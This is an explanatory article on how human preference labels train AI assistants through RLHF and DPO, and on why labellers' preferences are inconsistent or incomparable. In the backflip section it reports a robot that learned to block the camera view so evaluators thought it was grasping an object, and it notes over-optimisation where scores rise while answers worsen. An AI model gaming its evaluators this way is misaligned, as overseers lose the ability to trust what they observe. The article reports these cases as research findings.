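# What human preference labels can and cannot teach an AI assistant

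## How do human preference labels train an assistant?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model, a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In the first and largest stage of training, the network learns only to predict the next token of existing text, mostly from the internet. After this stage, it can continue a passage fluently but has no particular tendency to do what a user asks. Developers then train it further to answer requests, partly by using human judgments. They show a person two answers to the same prompt, record which one the person thinks is better, and repeat this many thousands of times. Each recorded judgment is a preference label, and the person who gives it is a labeller. A second network, the preference model (many papers call it a reward model), learns to predict the labels by giving each answer a score. The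 developers then train the assistant to write answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Researchers first used the procedure on simulated robots and Atari games. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied it to language models, on tasks such as continuing a story in a cheerful tone and summarising news articles. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail the version that became standard, which OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

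Readers can often tell when an answer is helpful, even though nobody has managed to write down a rule for it, so helpfulness looks like a natural target for training on preference labels. Accuracy looks harder to teach this way, because a labeller who reads two confident answers about a drug interaction may have no way of knowing which is true. How far this contrast holds depends on what a label records and how training uses it.

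### One prompt, two answers, one label

In February 2025, Lambert asked two assistants to "Write me a short poem about an optimistic goldfish," an example he uses in *Lecture 8* of his course on post-training (the training that follows the first stage). One assistant produced neat rhyming couplets in which the ocean grows inside the goldfish's heart. The other produced looser verse that plays on the three-second memory of goldfish. A reader can like one poem better even though neither is correct or incorrect.

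The answers that labellers compare usually come from the model being trained, not from rival products. Developers first put the model through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate good answers written by people. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this step. The tuned model then writes several answers to each of a further set of prompts, and labellers compare them.

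Some interfaces let labellers record how strongly they prefer an answer. Anthropic's early work, for example, used an eight-point scale from strong preference for one answer to strong preference for the other. Training normally discards the strength of the preference and keeps only which answer was chosen. To get more comparisons from each reading, Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank four to nine answers at once, which yields six to 36 pairs. Their team of about 40 contractors, who had passed a screening test and worked from written instructions, ranked answers to 33,000 prompts. The contractors had not written most of these prompts, so they also had to guess what the user wanted. Two labellers agreed on a comparison about 73% of the time.

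A preference label records which of two answers a person judged better. As Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the preferred answer is often not right in any absolute sense, and both answers may be wrong.

### From labels to scores

The preference model begins as a copy of the language model. Developers remove the last layer, which would have picked the next token, and put in its place one that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer together. Call the numbers for the two poems $r_A$ and $r_B$. A statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 turns them into a prediction about the labeller:

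$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Only the gap between the scores enters the formula. Each extra point of gap multiplies the odds that A wins by $e$, or about 2.7. To fit the scores to the labels, developers minimise the negative logarithm of the probability that the model had given to the labeller's actual choice:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

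The table works this out for three gaps.

| Score gap in A's favour | Predicted chance that the labeller picks A | Loss if she picks A | Loss if she picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |

After each batch of labels, an optimiser adjusts the network's weights so that chosen answers score a little higher and rejected ones a little lower. The size of the adjustment is proportional to the probability the model had given to the labeller making the opposite choice, so the weights change a lot when the model confidently predicted the wrong choice and barely change when it confidently predicted the right one. Because the same weights score every answer, training on goldfish poems also affects the scores of other poems, and of much else, that no labeller has seen.

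The scores have no natural zero. Adding five points to the score of every possible answer to the goldfish prompt leaves all the predictions the same. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state the general result in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Two scoring functions predict exactly the same preferences if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. So if a poem and a recipe written for different prompts score 3 and 1, we can't tell from the scores whether the poem is the better piece of work. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero by convention, shifting the scores so that answers written by their labellers averaged 0.

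In a test that split the labellers into five groups, preference models correctly predicted which response a labeller preferred 72.4% of the time for labellers whose judgments they had trained on, and 69.6% of the time for other labellers. The first figure is close to the rate at which the labellers agreed with one another.

### From scores to a trained assistant

The language model that writes the answers is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. This stage of training needs prompts but no new labels. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 unlabelled prompts. The policy writes a poem, the preference model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring poems more probable. The preference model's scores replace a labeller's judgments, so a person may never read the answers.

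Training on the score alone goes wrong. Ziegler and colleagues note that a policy free to maximise a positive-sentiment score without restraint would end up producing incoherent text. They therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the usual objective has kept this form:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

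Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model, usually the product of supervised fine-tuning. The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it is the average, over answers the trained policy writes, of the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under that policy and its probability under the starting model. It is zero if training has changed nothing, and it grows as the policy concentrates on answers that the starting model would rarely give.

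The number $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes that movement. If training has made one poem ten times as probable as before, the natural logarithm of that ratio is 2.3, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 the objective deducts 0.23 from the poem's score.

Developers accept this trade-off for several reasons. The preference model learned from answers close to the starting model's, and Ziegler and colleagues wanted to keep the policy in the range where the preference model's scores are meaningful. The penalty also preserves variety, since without it the policy could collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. Ouyang and colleagues use it to limit over-optimisation, in which the score can keep rising while the answers get worse by the standard the score was meant to represent.

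The best policy under this objective has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The optimal policy $\pi^*$ gives each answer the starting model's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divided by a constant $Z(x)$ that makes the probabilities add up to one. To prove this, note that for a given prompt the objective equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions match, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective.

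The best policy depends heavily on $\beta$. Consider a toy case where the two goldfish poems are the only possible answers, the starting model writes poem A 20% of the time, and A scores one point more than B, which corresponds to a 73% chance that a labeller picks it. The best policy writes A 40% of the time with $\beta = 1$, 65% with $\beta = 0.5$, and 99.98% with $\beta = 0.1$. A weak penalty can therefore make the policy write A almost every time, even though about one labeller in four would pick B. The formula also keeps an answer at zero probability if the starting model never gives it, whatever its score.

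$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can calculate it in practice. Developers instead approximate the solution by trial and error, traditionally with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO samples answers, subtracts the penalty from their scores, and makes each answer more or less likely depending on whether the result was better or worse than expected.

As the policy changes, its answers become less like the ones the labellers compared. Developers can respond by collecting labels on new answers, refitting the preference model and training the policy again. Ziegler and colleagues found that this helped little with tone of voice but did help with summaries. On one summarisation dataset, labellers preferred the policy trained with fresh labels 71% of the time.

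The procedure worked by the labellers' own standard. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to answers from GPT-3, the model it started from, in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from GPT-3 with 175 billion.

### The same labels without a separate preference model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the exact solution to train the language model directly on the labels. Rearranging the formula gives the score in terms of the policy: $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term contains the incalculable $Z(x)$, but it cancels out because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. For each label, the resulting loss makes the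 chosen answer more probable relative to the starting model and the rejected one less so, with the largest adjustments where the model currently has the pair in the wrong order. Developers don't need to fit a separate preference model or run reinforcement learning. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO on sentiment, summarisation and single-turn dialogue. It uses the same labels and the same assumption about how labellers choose, so it simplifies training but doesn't improve the information in the labels.

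### What labellers look for

Developers have to define "better" before they can ask labellers to judge it. Many adopted the criteria in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), an Anthropic paper that defines a well-aligned assistant as helpful, honest and harmless.

On this account, a helpful assistant makes a clear attempt to do the task or answer the question, as concisely and efficiently as it can, and asks for details when it needs them. Ideally, it also redirects misguided requests. For example, if someone wants to build a website in assembly language, it might suggest another approach.

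An honest assistant gives accurate information and is calibrated, so claims it makes with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. It is honest about its abilities and knowledge, and Askell and colleagues add that imitating what a humble expert would say does not count as honesty. It is also honest about its internal state, as far as possible.

A harmless assistant is not offensive or discriminatory, politely refuses to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb, and takes care when its advice could have serious consequences. What counts as harm varies between people, cultures and situations.

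Askell and colleagues call helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness "subtle and ambiguous criteria" and expect them to conflict, most plainly when a user wants help with something harmful. The honesty criterion covers both accuracy, meaning whether an answer is true, and honesty in the narrower sense, meaning whether the model's statements match what it represents as true, including how sure it is. A model can state a falsehood that it represents as true, or happen to give a correct answer while misreporting its confidence. Askell and colleagues thought honesty more objective than the other two criteria and suggested that more of it might be trainable without human input, for example through calibration training on factual claims.

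A preference label combines criteria such as helpfulness and honesty into one judgment. In Askell and colleagues' interface, people typically clicked once to pick the "most helpful and honest" of two responses. Ouyang and colleagues had to decide which criteria took priority. They put helpfulness to the user first in the training data, but asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because those mattered most to the researchers.

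### What part the labels play now

Human preference labels were central to post-training in 2022 but are now used alongside other signals. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces this change through published recipes. The standard recipe in 2022 and 2023 was InstructGPT's sequence of demonstrations, a preference model and reinforcement learning. In 2024, open recipes such as Tülu 3 added a stage with verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks such as running a unit test or comparing a response with a known answer. In 2025, DeepSeek's R1 made reinforcement learning on these rewards the main part of post-training. Several 2026 recipes train separate specialist models, for instance in mathematics or coding, and merge them into one model at the end.

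These longer sequences still include preference training. Tülu 3 used about a million preference pairs, compared with about 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. R1's last stage combined verifiable rewards on reasoning problems with preference models for general requests, which Lambert describes as a way to polish the model. This split makes sense because a maths answer can be checked against a key, unlike a poem.

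Preference labels can also come from another language model, which is called AI feedback. The model sometimes follows a written list of principles, as in the constitutional AI method that Anthropic published in 2022. In *Lecture 7* of the same course, Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs between one and ten dollars or more per prompt, and an AI label less than a cent. He says AI feedback has become the default. In a newer variant, a model grades each answer against a rubric, a checklist written for that prompt.

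People still provide preference labels, although early studies claimed that AI feedback could replace human labels entirely, at least for chat. Lambert reads later studies as favouring a mixture, with people judging the difficult comparisons and models judging most of the rest. He also reports a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI labels are consistent but have biases that the assistant learns in training. The claim about low bias in human labels deserves caution, because Lambert also lists flattery and length among the things that sway labellers. Frontier laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Human comparisons are also used to evaluate models. Arena, a company whose public leaderboard ranks models by users' choices between paired answers, reached annualised revenue of about 100 million dollars in 2026,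 within roughly eight months of starting to sell such tests to businesses.

Much of this section relies on Lambert, a practitioner who has commissioned preference data, and on training recipes that some developers have published. The makers of the leading closed models do not release full details of their training. Lambert says the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

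## In what sense are human preferences vague?

Two InstructGPT labellers comparing the same pair of answers chose differently about 27% of the time. A few more labels per pair would fix disagreement caused by carelessness, because careless errors in both directions tend to cancel out. But some pairs may have no better answer, and extra labels on those pairs would only measure the split more precisely. Both kinds of disagreement look the same in a dataset, as one label for answer A and another for answer B.

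### Five sources of inconsistent labels

Suppose a user writes, "My landlord won't fix the heating. What should I do?" and labellers have to choose between two answers.

Labellers' instructions may contain a vague term, meaning one with borderline cases. Philosophers often use the example of "bald". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, an exact count of a borderline man's hairs would not settle whether he is bald. Suppose the instructions tell labellers to choose the fullest answer that is still concise, and one answer takes 60 words while the other takes 180 and covers more. Two labellers can agree about everything the answers contain and still disagree about whether 180 words is concise.

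Two answers can also be good in such different ways that they are not precisely comparable. For example, one answer might be a letter the tenant can send tonight, while the other explains what a landlord has to repair and what to do if he refuses. The letter saves her work and the explanation helps her understand her position, but there may be no fact about how much saved work is worth how much understanding.

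A labeller may have no preference between a letter and an explanation until she has to choose. If she has just read a conversation about an eviction, legal risk is on her mind and she picks the explanation. After a conversation with an exhausted parent, she might have picked the letter. Her preference is constructed, meaning that she forms it while answering, so it depends on how and when someone asks.

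Other disagreements come from the word "helpful". One answer sympathises with the tenant and suggests ways to keep warm, while the other lists four steps for getting the repair done. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether labels reflect genuine preferences, notes that "helpful" can mean informative to one labeller, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. A labeller who looks for emotional support will consistently pick sympathetic answers, while one who looks for action will consistently pick lists of steps.

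Labellers also make plain mistakes. If one answer gives sound advice and the other only repeats the tenant's question, a labeller who picks the repetition has probably misread it or clicked the wrong button, and would correct the label if she looked again.

These sources need different remedies. Developers can reduce mistakes with attention checks and extra labels, define "helpful" so that labellers judge the same thing, and expose constructed preferences by varying the wording of a question or the order of the answers. Even together, these steps may not produce a ranking of the letter and the explanation, because a labeller may understand both answers and the instructions perfectly and still find neither better.

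### When neither answer is better

The letter and the explanation may not be equally good, even if neither is better. Suppose someone corrects a typo in the letter, making it better than the original. If the original letter and the explanation were equally good, the corrected letter would also be better than the explanation. But correcting one typo hardly seems enough to settle which of the two is better.

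Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. Write A for the letter, A+ for the corrected letter and B for the explanation:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A is not better than B, not worse than B, and not equally good.

The conclusion follows because anything better than A would also be better than whatever is exactly as good as A. *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang, 2002) gave the argument its name, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces a version about preferences to Luce, who published it in the 1950s and credited it to Raiffa. The best-known example, from Joseph Raz, is a choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and a slight improvement to the legal career does not make it the better choice.

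One response is that the letter is better, worse or exactly as good, and the labeller can't tell which. Chang replies with a choice between a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea. You have tasted both, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the original tea, but not better than the coffee. It is hard to see what fact about your own taste you could be missing.

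This reply is weaker when the question isn't about the chooser's own taste. Chang accepts that a sceptic could treat careers differently from drinks, and gives the example of a hiring committee that studies two philosophers' work exhaustively and concludes that neither shows more talent. She thinks the committee has positive evidence for its verdict, and that anyone who calls such verdicts mistaken has to explain why careful people make the same mistake so regularly. The same distinction applies to labels. A labeller is a good authority on which answer she likes, but a much weaker one on which would get the tenant's heating repaired, so if she says that neither would work better, she may just not know which would.

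If ignorance doesn't explain every case, the labeller's preferences may be incomplete. Decision theorists call a person's preferences complete if, for any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. If her preferences are incomplete, she has neither attitude towards some pairs. The small improvement distinguishes this from indifference, because an indifferent labeller would choose the corrected letter for any advantage, while one with incomplete preferences might still have no preference. The corresponding claim about the answers themselves is that they are incomparable, meaning that no positive comparison between them is true.

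Chang thinks this gives up on comparison too early. She argues that two options can be on a par, which is a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good. She starts with Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, but they don't seem exactly equal either. She then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last in a single respect, running from Michelangelo down to a very bad sculptor she calls Talentlessi. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. Chang holds that one small change in a single respect can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. If so, Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. Since none of the three usual relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo, some other relation must.

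The argument resembles a familiar puzzle about vagueness. Losing one hair never seems to make a man bald, yet anyone who applies that principle often enough will conclude that a man with no hair isn't bald. Chang recognises this and argues separately that vagueness doesn't explain her cases.

John Broome's rival account attributes hard comparisons to vagueness. In *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, Broome (1997) arranges options of one kind in order and compares each with a fixed option of another kind. In one example, he compares secure careers with different incomes to an adventurous career. We could similarly rank letters to the landlord from excellent to useless and compare each with the explanation. The excellent letters are better than the explanation and the useless ones are worse. In between, there may be a zone where the comparison has no determinate answer.

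Broome describes two possibilities for a letter in this zone. Under hard indeterminacy, it is false that the letter is better than the explanation and also false that the explanation is better than the letter. Incomparability and parity both take this form. Under soft indeterminacy, the two claims are neither true nor false, just as it may be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald. Soft indeterminacy consists entirely of vagueness.

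Broome's case against hard indeterminacy depends on what he calls the collapsing principle. Under this principle, x is better than y if it is false that y is better than x and not false that x is better than y. To support it, he imagines choosing which of two great Australians, Wye and Exe, to name a Canberra suburb after. If it is false that Wye is the greater of the two, but not false that Exe is, the suburb should clearly be named after Exe. Broome thinks this could be clear only if Exe were the greater Australian.

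If the zone were hard but had a blurred edge, then for a letter near the top of the zone, it would be false that the explanation is better and neither true nor false that the letter is better. The second claim would then not be false, so by the collapsing principle the letter would be better, which contradicts the assumption that this claim is neither true nor false. A hard zone must therefore have sharp edges, with one letter better than the explanation and the next, almost identical letter not better. Few people would expect "more helpful than" to have edges that sharp. Broome therefore concludes that vagueness rules out hard indeterminacy.

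Critics have offered many counterexamples to the collapsing principle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges that they weaken Broome's argument. Other philosophers defend his conclusion without relying on the principle. Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, argues that vagueness can explain most of the puzzling features of choices between options that are hard to compare. This view also needs few new assumptions, since everyone already accepts that some words are vague. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, denies that we must choose between vagueness and incommensurability, and builds a formal model that includes vagueness and several kinds of incommensurability.

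On Rabinowicz's analysis of value, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, one option is better than another if we are rationally required to prefer it, and two options are on a par if we are rationally permitted to prefer either. If the letter and the explanation are on a par, two labellers can choose differently without either making a mistake.

The disagreement between Chang and Broome affects how we should understand labelling guidelines. If a developer tells labellers to choose a ready-to-send document over an explanation, those who follow the rule will agree about the tenant's two answers. If Broome is right, the rule makes a vague word more precise. In a later paper, Chang grants that the small-improvement argument alone is consistent with vagueness, but maintains that settling a hard case by arbitrary stipulation doesn't determine how the options really compare. On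 her view, the labellers' agreement would show only that they had followed the rule.

The small-improvement argument is also a problem for any method that gives each answer a single score. If neither the letter nor the explanation is better, their scores must be equal, and any increase for the corrected letter would then put it ahead of the explanation. Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that replacing the number with a range can't represent parity either.

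### Answers from people without opinions

Labellers may also choose an answer without having thought carefully about the options, as research on surveys suggests people often do. The political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that when researchers asked the same people about the same political issues at different times, their answers on several issues were only weakly correlated. In Ghafouri and colleagues' account of his results, many respondents seemed to have no stable attitude to measure. Survey researchers call answers given without such an attitude non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and the distribution of answers shifts dramatically when a survey adds an "I don't know" option. Labellers who must choose between two answers have no such option.

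The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people don't have a complete ranking of options and instead construct their preferences from whatever considerations seem relevant when someone asks. Work he published with Sarah Lichtenstein in 1971 showed that people may choose A over B and yet rate B higher on a numerical scale. Others found that people choose differently when they read about a "90% survival rate" than when they read about a "10% mortality rate". Unlike a non-attitude, a constructed preference still carries some information, since it shows which considerations move a person in that setting.

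Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both in two datasets, chosen because the same person had rated identical or very similar items, which rarely happens in the larger datasets developers use for training. In PRISM, people rated chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100. Neither test used labels that compare two answers. A person counted as inconsistent on a pair of similar items if their two ratings differed by at least 15 points.

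By this measure, 36% of the similar pairs in PluriHarms received inconsistent ratings. The rate for PRISM is unclear because the main results report 136 of 683 pairs (20%) as inconsistent, while an appendix that uses the same similarity threshold reports 55% of almost 44,000 pairs. Inconsistency was widespread among raters in both datasets, with the median rater inconsistent on 56% of her own similar pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms.

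One study tested the stability of ratings over time using the 44 cases in PRISM where someone had rated exactly the same response to the same prompt from the same model and changed the rating by at least 15 points. The researchers classified 57% of these cases as non-attitudes. In one, a person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, and the researchers could not think of a preference that would explain such ratings of a greeting. They attributed another 32% to constructed preferences. For example, one person rated a chatbot's neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. The reply could seem balanced or evasive depending on what the rater had in mind. In four cases, or 9%, the rater seemed to have misread the response or misunderstood the task. For example, one person gave ratings of 47 and 1 to a response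 that merely repeated the prompt.

These percentages don't measure how common non-attitudes are, since all 44 cases were already inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also classified the cases by judgment, based partly on whether a stable preference was plausible for that type of content, so it is unsurprising that all 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings, counted as non-attitudes. Someone who rates a greeting 50 one day and 100 the next might also be using the scale differently while still preferring that greeting to a rude reply both times. Asking them to compare the two replies would not pick up that change in how they use the scale.

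To test the effect of wording, they used seven pairs of prompts from PluriHarms, three of which they judged to be equivalent. Across those three pairs, 71% of harm ratings differed by no more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. At the extreme, one person gave ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests for ways to manipulate boron levels in a nuclear reactor while overriding its safety systems. Some of the spread may reflect real differences between the prompts, because one of the three pairs was a question about the degrees that senior Goldman Sachs executives commonly hold and a question about where the bank's chief executive went to college. In the other four pairs, one prompt was meant to be clearly more harmful, but 8% of ratings put the two in the wrong order by more than 15 points.

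Ghafouri and colleagues' most consequential claim is that raters' inconsistency doesn't average out. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters rated harm 13.19 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Leaving out the less consistent raters also changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. If this is right, a developer who pools everyone's ratings gets a more permissive standard than the more consistent raters would set, and collecting more labels from the same mix of people won't change that.

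Both figures depend on an unusual measure of inconsistency. For each person, Ghafouri and colleagues compared the spread of ratings within a theme, such as self-harm, with the spread in random sets of that person's ratings. A rater who distinguished mild from severe prompts about self-harm would therefore look less consistent than one who rated them all alike. The 13-point difference could partly reflect people who treat every prompt on a sensitive theme as seriously harmful. The difference is also between two groups, although the paper's abstract presents it as the effect of removing one of them.

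The figure for changed verdicts has a similar weakness. In simulations, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether it scored above 50. Compared with votes drawn from everyone, 17 prompts changed verdict when only the more consistent raters voted, and 11 changed when only the less consistent ones did. But prompts that score near 50 can change verdict under many ways of choosing the five raters. The simulations show that some harm verdicts depend on who votes, but not that the more consistent raters are right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters, or giving them less weight, would produce better preference models.

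Ghafouri and colleagues argue against inattention as a simpler explanation for much of this inconsistency, noting that it persists among people who passed attention checks and varies with the wording and type of content. Raters' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in PluriHarms, so developers can't solve the problem by screening raters on these characteristics.

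They also write that many comparisons in RLHF involve clear differences in quality, and that labellers probably have stable preferences about those. Their doubts are limited to requests to judge political neutrality, harmfulness, emotional support or controversial advice. For example, labellers probably have a stable preference for a landlord letter that answers the tenant's question over one that ignores it, but may not have one about whether an assistant should have urged her to withhold rent.

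### What agreement rates can show

Agreement rates are the most common evidence about labels, but projects measure them in different ways. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) compared Anthropic researchers' choices with those of the crowdworkers who labelled the data. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 graduate students in computer science relabelled 720 pairs of answers from the same Anthropic data. Each student compared pairs of answers and, at a different time, rated the same answers individually.

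| Source | Whose choices | Options | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Two screened contractors | Ranked answers, read as pairs | about 73% |
| Bai and colleagues | A researcher and a crowdworker | A or B | about 63% |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Two students | A, B or no preference | 59% |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | One student, comparing and then rating separately | A, B or no preference | 60% |

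The 59% does not mean that the students did worse than the crowdworkers, because the students had three options and the crowdworkers had two. With two options, people who chose at random would agree half the time. With three options, chosen in the same proportions as the students chose them, they would agree only about 36% of the time. The students disagreed in 41% of cases, but in only 19% did one prefer A and the other B. In the other 22%, one had a preference and the other had none.

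Bai and colleagues called their 63% poor compared with similar projects, even though they had left out comparisons where the crowdworker reported only the weakest preference, which should have removed many of the closest calls. They had let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant, hoping that a diverse set of labels would be about as valuable for the money as a smaller, more carefully checked one. Ouyang and colleagues gave their contractors detailed instructions. Different meanings of "helpful" could therefore explain part of the gap between the projects, and so could differences in the answers. Bai and colleagues suspected that their sample of about 320 comparisons was unusually hard, since their preference models also did worse on it than on the full test set.

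The students' agreement with themselves is more revealing. The preferences Dsouza and Kovatchev derived from each student's separate ratings matched that student's direct comparisons only 60% of the time. Most mismatches involved a tie in one format, but in 12% of cases the preference reversed, much as in Lichtenstein and Slovic's work. Constructed preferences or mistakes could explain these reversals, but different understandings of quality between students can't.

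Dsouza and Kovatchev also found that few of the pairs of answers that produced strong disagreement in one format did so in the other, and concluded that disagreement depends more on the task than on the answers. The evidence for this is thin because only two students labelled each pair. If a pair split a large population evenly, two people drawn from it would agree half the time, so many evenly split pairs would look clear in one format or the other by chance.

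A single agreement rate is compatible with very different explanations. Some arithmetic shows how different they can be. Ouyang and colleagues' 73% could arise if:

- every pair has a better answer, and each labeller picks it 84% of the time;
- labellers all agree on 46% of pairs and choose at random on the rest;
- labellers never make mistakes, but 84% of them mean one thing by "helpful" and 16% mean something that leads to the opposite choice every time.

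Only in the second case do some pairs have no better answer. Even then, labellers might be choosing at random because they don't care rather than because the answers can't be ranked.

High agreement is easier to interpret. If labellers agree on a pair whatever the wording, order or occasion, the pair probably isn't a borderline case. The goal can still be vague, since people can agree about who is clearly bald without a precise definition of baldness. Agreement also doesn't show that the labellers are right. Bai and colleagues noticed that their crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work, even after being told that lying isn't helpful.

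Researchers can separate some of these explanations by asking the same labeller the same question again. Labellers who disagree only because they mean different things by "helpful" will repeat their choices, while those who answer at random will often change them. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a project with 10,000 labels would add $250 to its $5,000 cost. Repetition can't reveal what a consistent labeller means by "helpful", so Ghafouri and colleagues suggest using interviews and comparisons between groups to find out.

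The small-improvement argument suggests a further test, in which researchers find a pair of answers that splits labellers evenly, correct a typo in one answer, and ask the labellers again. If labellers were indifferent and noticed the correction, most of them should now choose the corrected answer. If the split barely changes, the two answers may not be precisely comparable. The test could not show whether Chang or Broome is right, since both expect a small improvement to leave some hard choices unsettled.

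## Why use preference labels when the goal is vague?

A developer who wants a helpful assistant could try to write down what makes an answer helpful and train the assistant on that. The argument for asking labellers instead has four premises:

1. People can often tell which of two answers is better without being able to define a good answer.
2. A written rule for a vague goal has to draw lines that the goal itself lacks.
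3. Labellers can compare two answers without a definition.
4. A preference model can generalise from many comparisons to answers that no labeller has seen.
5. Therefore, when a goal is vague, developers do better to learn it from comparisons than to write a rule for it.

Bai and colleagues came close to stating this conclusion. They expected human feedback to have its largest advantage over other techniques when people's intuitions are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate". They chose to study dialogue partly because people are so familiar with it.

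### Recognising a backflip

The idea is older than chat assistants. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) were interested in tasks whose goals are "complex, poorly-defined, or hard to specify". One of their examples is training a robot to scramble an egg. The ordinary approach requires a formula that turns the robot's sensor readings into a reward, and it is unclear what that formula should be. The researchers wanted a method that would work even if people could only recognise the right behaviour when they saw it.

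In a well-known demonstration, researchers used preference labels to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. A person watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the post that announced the work, the robot learned from about 900 of these choices, which took less than an hour of the person's time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, which produced a backflip they considered much less elegant.

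The backflip experiment is good evidence that people can teach a behaviour without defining it, but a backflip isn't especially vague. Most people would agree about whether a robot had done one, even though it is hard to describe in terms of joint angles and velocities. The experiment therefore supports using labels for goals that are hard to formalise, whether or not they are vague. Helpfulness is hard to formalise and also has borderline cases.

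Evaluators can also misjudge behavior when the goal is precise. In another task, a robot was supposed to grasp objects, but it learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, and evaluators couldn't see that it wasn't holding anything. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped evaluators judge depth. OpenAI concluded that the method is only as good as the evaluator's intuition about what looks correct.

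### Rules that draw lines

The handwritten backflip formula multiplies the robot's backward rotation by a factor that includes 0.3 times its height and two other terms with weights of 0.1 and 0.05. The ordinary idea of a backflip doesn't include a weight for height, but the researchers had to choose one because the formula wouldn't run without it.

A rule for conciseness has the same problem. Suppose a developer rewards answers to the tenant's question about her heating only if they are under 120 words. An answer of 119 words passes and one of 120 fails, though no reader would care about the difference. Training would then push the assistant to cut one word from the longer answer and give it no reason to shorten the other. A preference model also produces exact scores, but it derives them from many people's choices, so nobody has to pick a cutoff.

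The premise that vague goals are hard to write as rules is convincing for rules written in code, but less so for rules written in English, because the instruction "be concise" is as vague as the goal itself. In 2017 that instruction was of little use as a training signal because a program would have had to understand it. Within a few years, language models could apply such instructions well enough to label data.

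### What labellers still need to be told

Christiano and colleagues gave contractors a one- or two-sentence description of each task and asked them to compare pairs of clips, which usually took three to five seconds per pair. Contractors could also mark two clips as equally good. If they said they couldn't compare the clips, the researchers left the pair out. In some domains, people found comparisons easier to give than numerical scores, and the comparisons were just as useful for training.

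Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of the data, so their interpretations largely shaped it.

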